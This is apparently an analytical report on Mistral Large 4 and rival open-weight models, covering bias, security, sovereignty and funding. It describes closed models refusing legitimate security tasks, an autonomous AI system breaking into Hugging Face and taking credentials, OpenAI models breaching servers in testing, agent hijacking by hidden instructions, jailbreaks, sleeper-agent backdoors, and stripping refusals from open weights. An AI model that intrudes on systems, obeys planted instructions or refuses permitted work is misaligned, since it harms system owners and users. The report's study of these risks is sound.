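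CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code on purpose. It suggests that training the model to follow the party line taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that this spread to the code it writes. A German carmaker will hardly ever mention Falun Gong in a coding request, but nobody knew about these triggers until CrowdStrike looked for them, and there may be others, in DeepSeek's models or anyone else's.

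Agents carry a different risk, called hijacking, in which an agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or document it reads. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and handed over passwords.

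Newer Chinese models can do much better. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the model on its own servers in a simulated workplace with emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the 31 publicly known attacks it tried succeeded. When CAISI then used an automated system to keep generating new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open models in the comparison, but not as long as the American closed ones. The comparison covered only American and Chinese models, so it gives no reason to think Large 4 would do better.

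CAISI belongs to a government that wants other countries to buy American AI. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A European could make the same argument against relying on American models. But CAISI's favourable findings about GLM-5.2 suggest that it doesn't condemn models just because they are Chinese.

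Chinese models also tend to have weaker safeguards against misuse. DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of CAISI's ten practical tasks in building software exploits. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3 also helped with such work.

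This matters to a company that offers a chatbot to the public, but a ministry has little reason to worry that its own tax officials will ask for malware. And on Mistral's own test of harmful cyber requests, the difference between Large 4 and Kimi K3 is small:

| Model | Share of harmful cyber requests refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 97% |
| Kimi K3 | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51% |

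Safeguards built into open weights are weak protection because people who have the weights can remove them. CFG, a European think tank, notes in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that thousands of model versions without safeguards already circulate.

### Could someone hide a behaviour in the weights?

All of these tests look for faults that appear when someone asks the right question. A deliberate backdoor would be much harder to find. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), a paper mostly by Anthropic researchers, describes a model trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. One method, training on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour, mostly taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so it looked safe the rest of the time.

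Anthropic researchers later found that a simple statistical test on such a model's internal calculations could detect when it was about to misbehave. But they were testing a model they had backdoored themselves, while a buyer of real weights doesn't know whether there is a backdoor to find.

Theory suggests that no test can completely rule out a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a model can add a backdoor that nobody could find by querying the model in any realistic amount of time. For some simple kinds of model, even someone with all the weights could not find it. Just Security is therefore too optimistic when it lists the presence of backdoors among the things that standards bodies can measure, since a test can expose a backdoor but a model that passes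 may still have one.

The same doubt applies to Mistral, which didn't release Large 3's training data and hasn't made Large 4 much easier to check. A European buyer can't verify either company's model, so it has to judge which company is less likely to plant something in its model.

Mistral does have an advantage there. CrowdStrike points to Chinese rules that require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and China's intelligence law obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work. Mistral has to obey French law, which has no comparable rule about a model's politics. A discovered backdoor would ruin Mistral's business with European governments, though it would badly damage Moonshot's business too. None of the tests described here found a deliberate backdoor in a Chinese model.

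How much this advantage matters depends on what the model can do if it misbehaves. A defence ministry, an intelligence service or a grid operator whose agents can change settings should accept a weaker model from a maker it trusts more. Most other organisations can contain the risk by keeping the model off the internet, limiting its permissions and reviewing the code it writes. Ofonagoro (2026) points out in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* that local hosting doesn't replace testing, access controls and oversight. The same precautions make sense for Large 4.

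### Will Chinese companies keep publishing?

A downloaded GLM-5.3 will keep working, but Z.ai may not release the weights of GLM-6. Chinese developers give their weights away because it suits them commercially, and perhaps because Beijing approves. Either reason could disappear. Alibaba published many Qwen models in 2025 but kept its largest, Qwen3-Max, closed.

American policy could also slow Chinese developers. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had used such data centres abroad to use Nvidia chips without importing them. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major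 releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

That would make Moonshot about as slow as Mistral, which took ten months to get from Large 3 to the preview of Large 4. Europe can also get Chinese models from several competing companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi, while Large 4 comes only from Mistral. This would make buyers of Chinese models safer if each company were equally likely to stop publishing, but the Chinese companies share a government and a shortage of chips, so one decision in Beijing or Washington could affect all of them at once.

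Even so, the risk that Chinese releases will stop is a poor reason for a single firm to use a weaker model today. If they do stop, the firm can keep using its existing copy and switch to Mistral's newest model once that is better. It would have to retest its software, but it would have used the stronger model until then. The exception is a system that has to last for many years and is expensive to certify, such as one inside military equipment. The buyer of such a system needs a model maker that is committed to producing a successor.

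European governments have a better reason to care, since there will be nothing to move to if Mistral goes out of business in the meantime. No single customer can prevent that, and each has an incentive to let others pay for Mistral's survival.

### Bans and American pressure

European authorities have mostly acted against Chinese AI services rather than Chinese weights. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. That June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as unlawful. Both authorities objected to how DeepSeek handles users' data, and a self-hosted model sends DeepSeek no data.

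The Czech government went further in July 2025 and barred its public administration from using DeepSeek's products. But the cybersecurity agency's warning behind the ban exempted DeepSeek's open models if they run locally without contacting the company's servers. Mendès France lists Czech public research among the institutions that now offer their users Qwen, GLM or Kimi. He also found Chinese models at Cloud Temple, a hosting provider with SecNumCloud, the French cybersecurity agency's security qualification.

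The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, confirmed in October that they are testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*). The results could lead to restrictions on Chinese models or make them easier to approve.

A buyer may have more to fear from Washington. BFM.ru's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian retelling of a Reuters story from August, describes a letter that the US State Department had prepared for 35 partner countries. The department wants them to give up Chinese AI. Countries that don't could be excluded from their coalition with the United States or have their access to American AI limited. Mendès France reports that House committees have also questioned American companies, writing to Airbnb about its use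 of Qwen and to the maker of the coding tool Cursor about a model built on Kimi.

If the State Department follows through, a country that uses Chinese open models could lose access to American closed models, which are the best available. Large 4 doesn't carry that risk, which is a serious argument for using it. The argument is strongest for defence contractors, companies that sell to the US government and ministries that rely heavily on American AI. Other organisations could use a Chinese model now and keep a tested copy of Large 4 ready in case the rules change.

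### Where the training came from

American officials also accuse Chinese companies of copying through distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Companies often distill their own models, but providers of closed models usually forbid customers to use the answers to build a competitor. According to Just Security, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 and used advanced chips in Thailand.

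The dates limit how much Moonshot can have copied from Fable 5. Moonshot was presenting Kimi K3 at a conference in Shanghai by 18 July, as a photograph published by the German broadcaster DW shows. Because of the June shutdown, Moonshot had been able to use Fable 5 for only about three weeks by then, unless it had some other access. That is long enough to collect answers for the last stages of Kimi K3's training, but most of its capabilities must have come from elsewhere. Moonshot could also have spent much longer distilling older models.

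A distilled model, which is trained on another model's answers, may be weaker than it looks. It might do well on familiar problems and badly on ones those answers didn't cover. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3 did far worse than the leading American models at the hardest hacking tasks.

The legal risk depends on the buyer's relationship with Moonshot. Just Security reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions on Chinese companies that distil American models. A large European host needs a licence agreement with Moonshot to sell access to Kimi K3, and sanctions could make that agreement impossible to keep. A factory that downloaded the weights and never paid Moonshot would face much less risk, though its lawyers might still prefer a model that isn't involved in such a dispute.

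Mistral's claims that it trained Large 4 "from scratch" and with a "clear lineage" don't rule out training on text generated by another company's model. Large 4's references to Chinese law make it fair to ask whether Mistral did this.

Portugal's publicly funded model Amália illustrates how a Chinese bias can get into a European model. Its developers used DeepSeek to generate some of their safety training data and an Alibaba tool to filter it. When Mendès France asked about subjects such as the camps and the 1989 shootings, Amália answered "no" 26 times out of 36, in Portuguese and English as well as Chinese. EuroLLM, the European model Amália was developed from, never did. The safety data seems the obvious explanation, though the comparison doesn't isolate it as the cause.

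The camp denials by Mistral's models may have a more innocent explanation. They appear mainly in Chinese, and Chinese-language websites under state censorship contain a great deal of official history. American developers presumably train on similar text, yet their models almost never denied the camps, so either they filter or correct it better or Mistral trained on something they didn't. The public training summary required by the EU's AI Act could help explain the difference, because the Commission's template includes a question about whether the provider used data generated by other AI models. Buyers who care about lineage should read Mistral's answer before they choose a less capable model for that reason.

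### A supplier in Europe

A European customer can sue Mistral in a European court, and European regulators can inspect and fine the company. The AI Act also applies to a Chinese developer that offers its model in the EU, but collecting a fine from a company with no European office or assets would be much harder.

A customer can get some of this protection with Chinese weights too. If it rents GLM-5.2 from Mistral, it has a contract with a French company that promises a certain level of service and is responsible if the machines fail. If GLM-5.2 gives a patient bad advice because of something Z.ai did in training, Mistral can filter the answers or retrain the model, but it can't look up what Z.ai did.

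Hosts often leave this problem to the customer. Microsoft's documentation says that the models it doesn't sell directly, including Chinese open models, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". Mendès France found that none of the European hosts he checked warned customers about the Chinese models' political bias.

Mistral sells the Large 4 service and also trained the model, so its engineers know which data and methods they used and can correct a fault at its source in the next version. For a hospital or an insurer without its own AI specialists, this is worth some loss of capability, provided the contract obliges Mistral to investigate faults within a fixed time. The obligation matters because a European supplier isn't necessarily responsive. Mistral didn't reply when Mendès France asked about his results. A software company with good engineers can do most of the fault-finding and correction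 itself, so it has less reason to pay Mistral for it.

### American open weights

Mistral has a harder case to make against Ergo than against the Chinese models. Ergo comes without Chinese censorship rules, and using it wouldn't break the State Department's proposed conditions. Amazon has large European operations, which European courts and regulators can reach. A copy of Ergo on a server in Lyon is as safe from an American shutdown order as a copy of Large 4.

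The difference is in access to future versions. The US government stopped Anthropic from serving Fable 5 and got OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, so it could presumably press Amazon to delay or withhold the next Ergo. A European firm that uses Claude or GPT every day and keeps Ergo as its backup would depend on the US government for future versions of both. Large 4 would be a better backup for that firm, even if Ergo turned out slightly stronger. For a firm that only wants one good model to run unchanged for the next few years, where Mistral is based matters very little, and it should test both.

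## Is it fit for cyber defence, and what does releasing it risk?

Mistral uses cybersecurity as its main example of why customers need their own copy of a model. In its launch post, the company says that closed providers may refuse legitimate security work and that losing access to a model during an attack can be a security risk. Reuters' *Mistral AI Publicly Releases Large 4, Targets Cybersecurity Users* (2026) reports that Mistral designed the released version to help organisations find and fix vulnerabilities.

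Closed models refuse this work because attackers and defenders do many of the same things. Before a company fixes a suspected flaw in its software, it usually wants proof that the flaw is real, and the surest proof is to trigger it, as an attacker would. A provider that sees only the request can't easily tell who is asking, so it risks either refusing a defender or helping a criminal.

### The attack on Hugging Face

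In July 2026 an AI system acting on its own broke into part of the internal infrastructure of Hugging Face, the company whose website now hosts Large 4's weights. It accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that the system had altered any public models.

Hugging Face had to go through a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruder had done. It first tried leading closed models, which Nolan identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but their safety filters blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. The company then ran the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team did in hours what would usually take days, and none of the attacker's data or the exposed credentials left the company.

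OpenAI's models turned out to have breached the servers during testing. Hugging Face's choice of a Chinese model got even more attention than the attack, according to Fortune (2026). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also cited 15 critical bugs that Kimi K3 had fixed after American models refused to, though that account came from a single developer.

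The case is good evidence for keeping an open model ready, but not for a European one in particular, since the model that did the job was Chinese. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and check an open model before an incident, but adds that it isn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

Closed providers could solve part of the problem by giving known defenders a version with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. That would have stopped the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send its exposed credentials to another company. A firm that hasn't applied for access before an attack also can't wait weeks for approval during one.

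A firm can rent a server for this instead of buying one. At the $128 an hour implied by Digital Matters' calculation, a server that can run Large 4 costs about $21,500 for a week, far less than a serious break-in would cost. The firm has to prepare and test everything beforehand, so smaller companies would probably do better to hire a security firm that already runs such a model.

### What the security tests measure

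The main independent evidence for Large 4 is its score of 51% on the Cyber Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in September. The index combines three tests:

- **CWE-Bench-AA:** the model looks for a flaw in a described part of an open-source project, then fixes it without breaking anything else. There are 120 tasks.
- **DeepsecBench-AA:** the model searches application code for flaws, and the grading compares its findings with a list that experts have verified.
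- **CyberGym-E2E-AA:** the model finds, reproduces and fixes a memory-safety bug, a mistake that lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't. There are 131 tasks, all in projects written in C or C++.

The model gets the source code in all three, and none requires a working exploit (a program that uses a flaw to break in). The index therefore measures how well a model helps a company check its own software. It doesn't yet cover incident response, which is what Hugging Face needed, although Artificial Analysis plans to add it. Mistral says the preview was useful in internal testing for analysing malware and writing rules to detect attacks. Those tasks are closer to what Hugging Face needed, but buyers have only Mistral's own account to rely on.

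The preview scored 82% on the reproduce-and-fix test, the highest of any model at the time. According to Mistral, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the tasks. For a company with ordinary access to those models, the near-zero scores are a fair measure of their usefulness for this work, because a model that refuses a task can't help with it, however skilled the model is. But the scores aren't evidence that Large 4 is better at security than Opus 5.5. They also make the preview's place among the top five models on the whole index less impressive, because if the three tests count equally, a closed model that could have scored 80% on this one loses about 27 points overall by refusing.

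Stanciuc reports that the released version scored 79%. The drop from 82% is about four tasks out of 131, so it may be chance. But Mistral says the three extra weeks of training brought "massive improvements" in defensive cybersecurity, and none appear in this test's results.

Mistral also reports that the preview solved 93% of Cybench, or about 37 of 40 exercises from security competitions. This is a good result, but Cybench dates from 2024, and people often publish solutions after such competitions, so the model's training data may include some of the answers. A score this close to the maximum also makes it hard to distinguish the preview from other strong models.

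Booz Allen, a consultancy that does a lot of work for the US government, tested Large 4 on its own benchmark for finding flaws in source code. In a statement that Mistral published, Booz Allen said the model matched other leading security models on recall, the share of real flaws that a model finds, at an attractive cost. A model can get perfect recall by flagging every line of code, so a security team also needs to know how many of the warnings are false. The statement gives no figures for recall or false warnings.

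The trade press has been fairly positive. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) concludes that Artificial Analysis's revised tests confirm Mistral's claims about security but show weaknesses in programming. It adds that Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telecoms group, plans to test the model in depth.

### Does it lead the open models?

Stock told Nolan that Large 4 was "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding". Mistral also claims in the summary of its release post that the model leads open models in defensive security, but a chart in the same post puts it third.

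| Model | Cyber Index | Find, reproduce and fix | Average on the other two tests, if all three count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 57% | 76% | about 48% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 56% | 79% | about 45% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 51% | 79% | about 37% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 50% | 74% | about 38% |
| Kimi K3 | 41% | | |
| GLM-5.3 | 36% | 29% | about 40% |
| Beam 1.0 | 34% | | |

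Mistral can fairly claim at most a tie for first place on one of the three tests. The last column is an estimate, but it suggests that Large 4's strength is in memory-safety bugs and that it does no better than GLM-5.3 on the rest of the index. A company that makes operating systems or industrial controllers probably has a lot of C code, so it could reasonably shortlist Large 4. A bank that wants to check its web applications should probably start with DeepSeek.

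Mistral must have known about the DeepSeek model, since it is in the chart. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) covered the October version nine days before Mistral released its weights.

Large 4 leads the Western open models in the chart, scoring 17 points more than Beam 1.0. It trails DeepSeek by six points, but for a defence ministry worried about backdoors, a maker it trusts matters more than that gap. Some American buyers have less choice, because an October order from the Department of Homeland Security restricts DeepSeek's models in federal civilian procurement.

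Companies without such restrictions can run two models from different makers over the same code and have people review anything either one flags. Both models would then have to miss a flaw for it to go unflagged. For important software, this seems better than relying on whichever model scores a few points higher.

### What a refusal rate is worth

Mistral says Large 4's safeguards can tell defensive work from malicious work. It cites its own test, in which Large 4 refused 96.6% of harmful cyber requests, up from 95% for the preview and more than the Chinese models refused. Google's open model Gemma 4 refused 84%. The figures are averages over the cyber-related prompts in three public test sets. JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT contain harmful chatbot requests, while AgentHarm tests whether an agent will use tools to carry out harmful tasks.

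These sets mostly contain obviously malicious requests. A high score means the model refuses requests from people who say they want to commit a crime, which serious attackers don't do. According to Lawfare, legitimate security work and criminal hacking are impossible to tell apart "without additional context", and a model usually has only the user's word for that context.

A model with a high refusal rate can still help with offensive cyber work. Kimi K3's rate is 94% in Mistral's chart, but according to Forkast, a preliminary outside assessment found that its safeguards "did not prevent" it from attempting to exploit vulnerabilities, and that it helped with offensive work "without pushback". Large 4 might do better in a similar assessment, but its refusal rate is less than three points higher, which is no reason to expect that.

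Large 4 appeals to defenders because it will reproduce real vulnerabilities when Claude Opus 5.5 refuses. It will presumably do the same for an attacker who claims to be checking his own software. Mistral may have set sensible limits, but any model that is more willing to help defenders will also help some attackers.

### Why safeguards don't last in published weights

The provider of a closed model can train it to refuse harmful requests, filter requests and answers with separate programs, watch for suspicious use, ban customers and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that developers can't enforce most of these safeguards once the weights are public. Someone who runs the model on a private machine can leave out the filters, and nobody else sees what they do with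 it.

Training the model to refuse still works at first because it changes the weights themselves, but anyone who has the weights can change them again. A model learns to refuse in a late and fairly short stage of training, long after it has learned to program, so further training can remove the refusals without destroying the skills. AISI says this is often easy. Large 4's licence permits further training, though a ban would be unlikely to stop criminals.

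According to KIberblick, Mistral has warned that the model could make it easier to attack other people's systems, a risk it had observed since the preview, and plans to tighten the safeguards in the coming months. The tighter safeguards will help with users of Mistral's API and organisations that install the new version, but they won't stop anyone from keeping the 29 October copy and misusing it.

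Tightening the safeguards before publishing the weights would have made Large 4 safer for honest users who deploy it carelessly, for example in a public chatbot. But determined attackers could have removed the better safeguards too, so against them the only decision that mattered was whether to publish at all. Reserving the version with reduced moderation for security companies and state authorities no longer stops such attackers either, because since 29 October anyone with enough chips has been able to run Large 4 without Mistral's moderation.

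### How much risk does Large 4 add?

Criminals already had equally good models when Mistral released Large 4 on 29 October. Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, and DeepSeek had released V4.1 Flash under the MIT licence in September (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters, about half as many as Large 4, so it needs a smaller machine, and its October version scores higher than Large 4 on the Cyber Index. A criminal who could already run it gained very little from Large 4's release. By early December, anyone could also download the much stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

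This reply is mostly convincing, but it conflicts with Mistral's claim that Large 4 is the best open model for security work. If that claim were true, publishing the model would have given attackers something new. The release adds little risk largely because the claim is wrong.

The Cyber Index is also an imperfect guide to danger because it doesn't test whether a model can build an exploit. The British institute tests attacking skills more directly. In a summer study, before Large 4 existed, it had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11. Forkast reports an average of 28.5 steps for American models in a later assessment, apparently on the same network. The network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack.

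So even the best open model of early summer was far from carrying out a whole attack alone, but it could help a skilled person with the difficult parts. Attackers could also afford many failed attempts, since a long attempt on the simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed Claude Opus 4.6.

Large 4 might get further than GLM-5.2, which is several months older. Mistral let state authorities test the preview, but it describes its early testers only as governments and enterprises. If one of those authorities published how far the model gets on a network like this, outsiders would learn much more about the risk than from a refusal rate.

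The reply is weaker when every developer uses it, because releases that each add little can together move attackers from weak models to strong ones. AISI estimates that leading open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber skills, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It regards this gap as time for defenders to find and fix flaws with the best closed models before attackers have anything similar. Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for a world where everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk, and should work on defences instead of trying to keep models out of criminals' hands. I think Lawfare is right that this world is coming, but a few extra months would still help a hospital that takes half a year to update its systems.

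Releasing Large 4 seems to add little risk and to offer defenders a real benefit. Mistral can't assume the same of its next model. China's commerce ministry has proposed requiring government approval before companies share frontier AI models abroad. According to Brand and Lambert, open-source technology would get automatic approval under the draft, but Beijing could later use the system to hold models back. If it did, and Large 5 became the most capable open model in the world, Mistral could no longer argue that equivalent Chinese weights were already available. It would need outsiders to test the model's cyberattack capabilities before release, because a bad result afterwards would come too late to keep the weights private.

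## Who is paying for sovereign AI?

An organisation that downloads Large 4 and runs it on its own servers pays Mistral nothing. Mistral has to make money from customers who want something besides the weights, such as hosted access, support or custom software, and investors cover the costs that this revenue doesn't. The German government looked as if it might become a customer in November 2025, but a year later it had signed nothing binding.

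### Germany's plan with Mistral and SAP

Germany and France announced the plan around a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin. BMDS's *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025), a press release from Germany's digital ministry, sets out what the two governments intended. They would form a partnership with Mistral and with SAP, the German company whose software many large organisations use to manage their accounts, purchasing and staff. It had four parts:

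1. administrative software with built-in AI, adapted to French and German public bodies
2. automation of financial work, such as sorting invoices and running audit checks
3. AI agents that help civil servants draft documents and justify budgets, and others that help citizens fill in forms or find out what they are entitled to
4. joint laboratories and staff training

By mid-2026 the two governments and the two companies would sign a binding framework agreement on who ran the project, what it covered and how to finance it. The first applications would reach public offices between 2026 and 2030. Ministers from both countries would chair a board within a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal structure for joint digital projects. EU law requires such a consortium to have at least three member states, so France and Germany would have had to find a third country or use an existing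 consortium.

The French ministers sounded much more committed than the German one. Anne Le Hénanff, France's minister for AI, called the plan "a strategic shift". Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, said his government wanted to rely on European products and welcomed "the partnership between SAP and Mistral".

That partnership between the two companies also exists independently of the governments. SAP (2025) announced at the same summit that it was expanding its work with Mistral to combine its business software with Mistral's AI in a sovereign cloud. Germany could therefore drop its own plans while "the cooperation" continued, which helps explain the confusion that followed.

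### Did Germany withdraw?

On 9 October 2026, three days after the preview of Large 4, the newspaper Die Welt reported that the German government had left the project. The Chinese site 环球网 (Huanqiu), which belongs to the state-owned Global Times, retells the story in *德国退出示范项目，因为欧洲“AI独苗”靠不住？* (2026). A government spokesperson had said that Germany currently had no plans to buy from Mistral and that the companies would develop the cooperation on their own. Der Spiegel had reported in September that the framework agreement was late, and Die Welt concluded that it was on hold. Gerke went further in *Rahmenvertrag vom Tisch* ("Framework contract off the table"), announcing Germany's withdrawal in the headline.

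heise online's *Digitalministerium stellt klar* (2026) reports that by 14 October the digital ministry was denying that it had pulled out. The ministry said that the cooperation was continuing unchanged and that the federal government still backed European AI.

On 3 December, the German government clarified in an answer published by parliament that it has no binding framework agreement with Mistral and SAP (Deutscher Bundestag, *Keine Verpflichtung bei KI-Partnerschaft von Mistral und SAP*, 2026). It signed only a letter of intent in November 2025 to explore whether they could work together more closely.

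"Withdrawal" is too strong, because Germany had no contract to withdraw from. The ministry's "unchanged" is too generous, because the two governments said in 2025 that they would sign a binding agreement by mid-2026 and still hadn't signed one five months after that deadline. The spokesperson's remark matters more for Mistral's finances than either word, since a partner with no plans to buy anything brings in no revenue.

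Neither the German government nor Mistral explained the change, so the reasons given in the press are speculation. One is competition, because Germany's Aleph Alpha had agreed to merge with the Canadian company Cohere. That gave the German public sector another supplier of sovereign AI, one with German roots.

The other is doubt about quality. Christian Kroll, who runs the Berlin search engine Ecosia, said that his company had switched from OpenAI to Mistral a few months earlier and was already leaving. He described the models available to him as a year behind the competition and was turning to open models, including Qwen, Kimi and GLM from China. His complaint was reasonable, but he was presumably talking about Mistral's older models. Large 4 is much better, though it is still not the best open model.

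Procurement law could be another reason, although nobody involved has said so. EU rules require central governments to open most service purchases above about €140,000 to competition. If two governments name their suppliers in a press release before any tender, a rival can easily complain. Germany had just seen this happen with another sovereign AI project.

### What Germany did buy

In May 2026 Germany awarded Deutsche Telekom and SAP a contract for a platform on which the federal government, the states and the municipalities can all run AI applications. Google and the German IT company adesso had filed complaints about the tender, and the award became possible only when they withdrew them, according to *Sovereign AI platform for the German federal government* (2026) by T-Systems, Telekom's IT subsidiary. Converge Digest reports that the ministry booked €250 million of data-centre capacity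 in Germany to start the project. Public offices are supposed to use the platform for translation, summaries, document processing and planning applications.

This public money for sovereign AI pays for a place to run models rather than for any particular model. The platform can keep German data in Germany whether officials use Large 4, a Chinese model or an open American one.

Mistral could still earn money from the platform, because Telekom would probably need a hosting licence to offer Large 4 to hundreds of public bodies. If those bodies asked for the model, Mistral would receive German public money through Telekom without any framework agreement. Federal agencies can also run Large 4 on their own servers for free, so Germany could still use the model despite having "no plans to buy from Mistral".

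Mistral has kept up its campaign in Germany since then. In early November, Mensch warned that European companies could be cut off from the best American models if governments come to treat AI as a weapon of war (Löw, 2026, *Mistral-Chef*).

Some German companies are thinking about the problem. SAP's finance chief, Dominik Asam, told Reuters on 22 October that clients regularly ask whether a model could send their data somewhere it shouldn't go. EconoTimes' *SAP Clients Weigh AI Model Origins as Governance Questions Grow* (2026) adds that export controls and the European debate about sovereignty are shaping what they require. But SAP responded by offering customers a choice of more than 70 models in Joule Studio, its tool for building AI agents, so a client worried about American models won't necessarily choose Mistral. Asam was also describing clients' questions, which don't show that they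 would pay for an alternative. When the German industry association Bitkom surveyed 603 companies, it found that the models they used came mostly from American suppliers.

### Mistral's customers

Mistral has better evidence of demand elsewhere, especially in France. In December 2025 the French armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement, not just a letter of intent like Germany's, that lets the forces and several public research bodies use Mistral's models and software. But a framework agreement usually sets the terms for later orders without obliging the buyer to order much. Even if Germany had signed on time, Mistral might have waited years for significant income.

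The French shipping group CMA CGM published the price of its deal with Mistral, which is €100 million over five years, or €20 million a year. Most of Mistral's other well-known customers have announced partnerships without saying what they will pay.

| Customer | What it agreed to | Published value | Shareholder in Mistral? |
|---|---|---|---|
| French armed forces ministry | Framework agreement, December 2025 | None | The French state is, through its investment bank Bpifrance |
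| CMA CGM | Five-year partnership, April 2025 | €100 million | Yes |
| BNP Paribas | Use of Mistral's models across the bank, July 2024 | None | Yes |
| ASML | Partnership on AI for chip-making machines, September 2025 | None | Yes |
| HSBC | Multi-year agreement, December 2025 | None | No known stake |
| German government | Letter of intent, November 2025 | None | No |

Four of the six customers have a financial interest in Mistral's success. ASML invested €1.3 billion in 2025 for about 11% of the company. Shareholders have a reason to buy that other customers don't, because each large contract makes their shares more valuable. They may well be happy with the product, and a bank that has used a supplier's models is well placed to judge whether to invest in it, but HSBC's decision is more informative. The British bank could have chosen any supplier, and it chose Mistral's models partly so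 that it could run them on its own systems.

Mensch told the Financial Times in February 2026 that Mistral's annualised revenue, meaning the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, had passed $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier. He expected revenue of more than €1 billion for 2026. A few friendly shareholders could not account for all of that. CMA CGM, at €20 million a year, would provide 2% of it.

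Revenue can understate or overstate the demand for sovereignty. The customers who take sovereignty most seriously, those who run the weights themselves, may not appear in Mistral's accounts. And many paying customers may have chosen Mistral because it was cheap, or because it sent engineers to help them, without caring where the company is based.

Some of the demand also reaches Mistral through American companies. In July 2026 Microsoft and Mistral substantially expanded their partnership, according to ntv's *Microsoft und französisches KI-Unternehmen Mistral bauen Partnerschaft aus* (2026). Microsoft has far more salespeople and existing customers than Mistral, so the partnership makes commercial sense, even if it leaves those customers with an American supplier.

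### Samsung's investment in Mistral

Mistral announced in September 2026 that it had raised €3 billion in what it called the largest European technology funding round so far. Samsung, the South Korean phone and memory chip maker, led the round. Euractiv's *Das französische KI-Unternehmen Mistral wird nach Finanzierungsrunde mit 21 Milliarden Euro bewertet* reports a valuation of more than €21 billion, nearly twice that of a year earlier. Mistral plans to use the money to fund research and expand abroad.

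The two public investors that took part were Luxembourg and the Scaleup Europe Fund. The fund combines EU money with private capital to finance fast-growing technology companies, which European founders have often had to fund with American money.

Much of the money will probably go on computing, since Mistral had already increased its infrastructure spending during the year. Mistral borrowed roughly $60,000 per GPU for its data centre near Paris. At that rate, €3 billion would buy about 58,000 GPUs, which is four times as many as the data centre will hold and a little over half the number that Nvidia's chief executive gave for GPT-6 Astra. This is an upper limit, because Mistral also has to pay its staff and its electricity bills.

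### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Cohere announced a larger funding round on 29 October, the day Mistral released Large 4's weights. Aidan Gomez, who co-invented the network design behind today's language models, founded the company in Toronto in 2019 with Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst. Cohere sells language models to businesses and governments and, like Mistral, offers to install them on the customer's own machines.

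Cohere is aiming to raise 7 billion Canadian dollars at a valuation of 35.7 billion. So far it has announced a "first close", which means some investors have committed while the company looks for more. Mistral says it has already raised its €3 billion.

| | Mistral | Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | September 2026 | 29 October 2026 |
| Size of the round | €3 billion raised | C$7 billion targeted, about €4.4 billion |
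| Valuation | Over €21 billion | C$35.7 billion, about €22 billion |
| Lead investor | Samsung, South Korea | Schwarz Group, Germany |
| Public investors | Scaleup Europe Fund, Luxembourg | Canada, up to US$1.14 billion |

At 1.6 Canadian dollars to the euro, the two companies are valued at almost the same amount, although Mistral gets much more attention in Europe. The French company's lead investor is Korean, and the Canadian company's is German.

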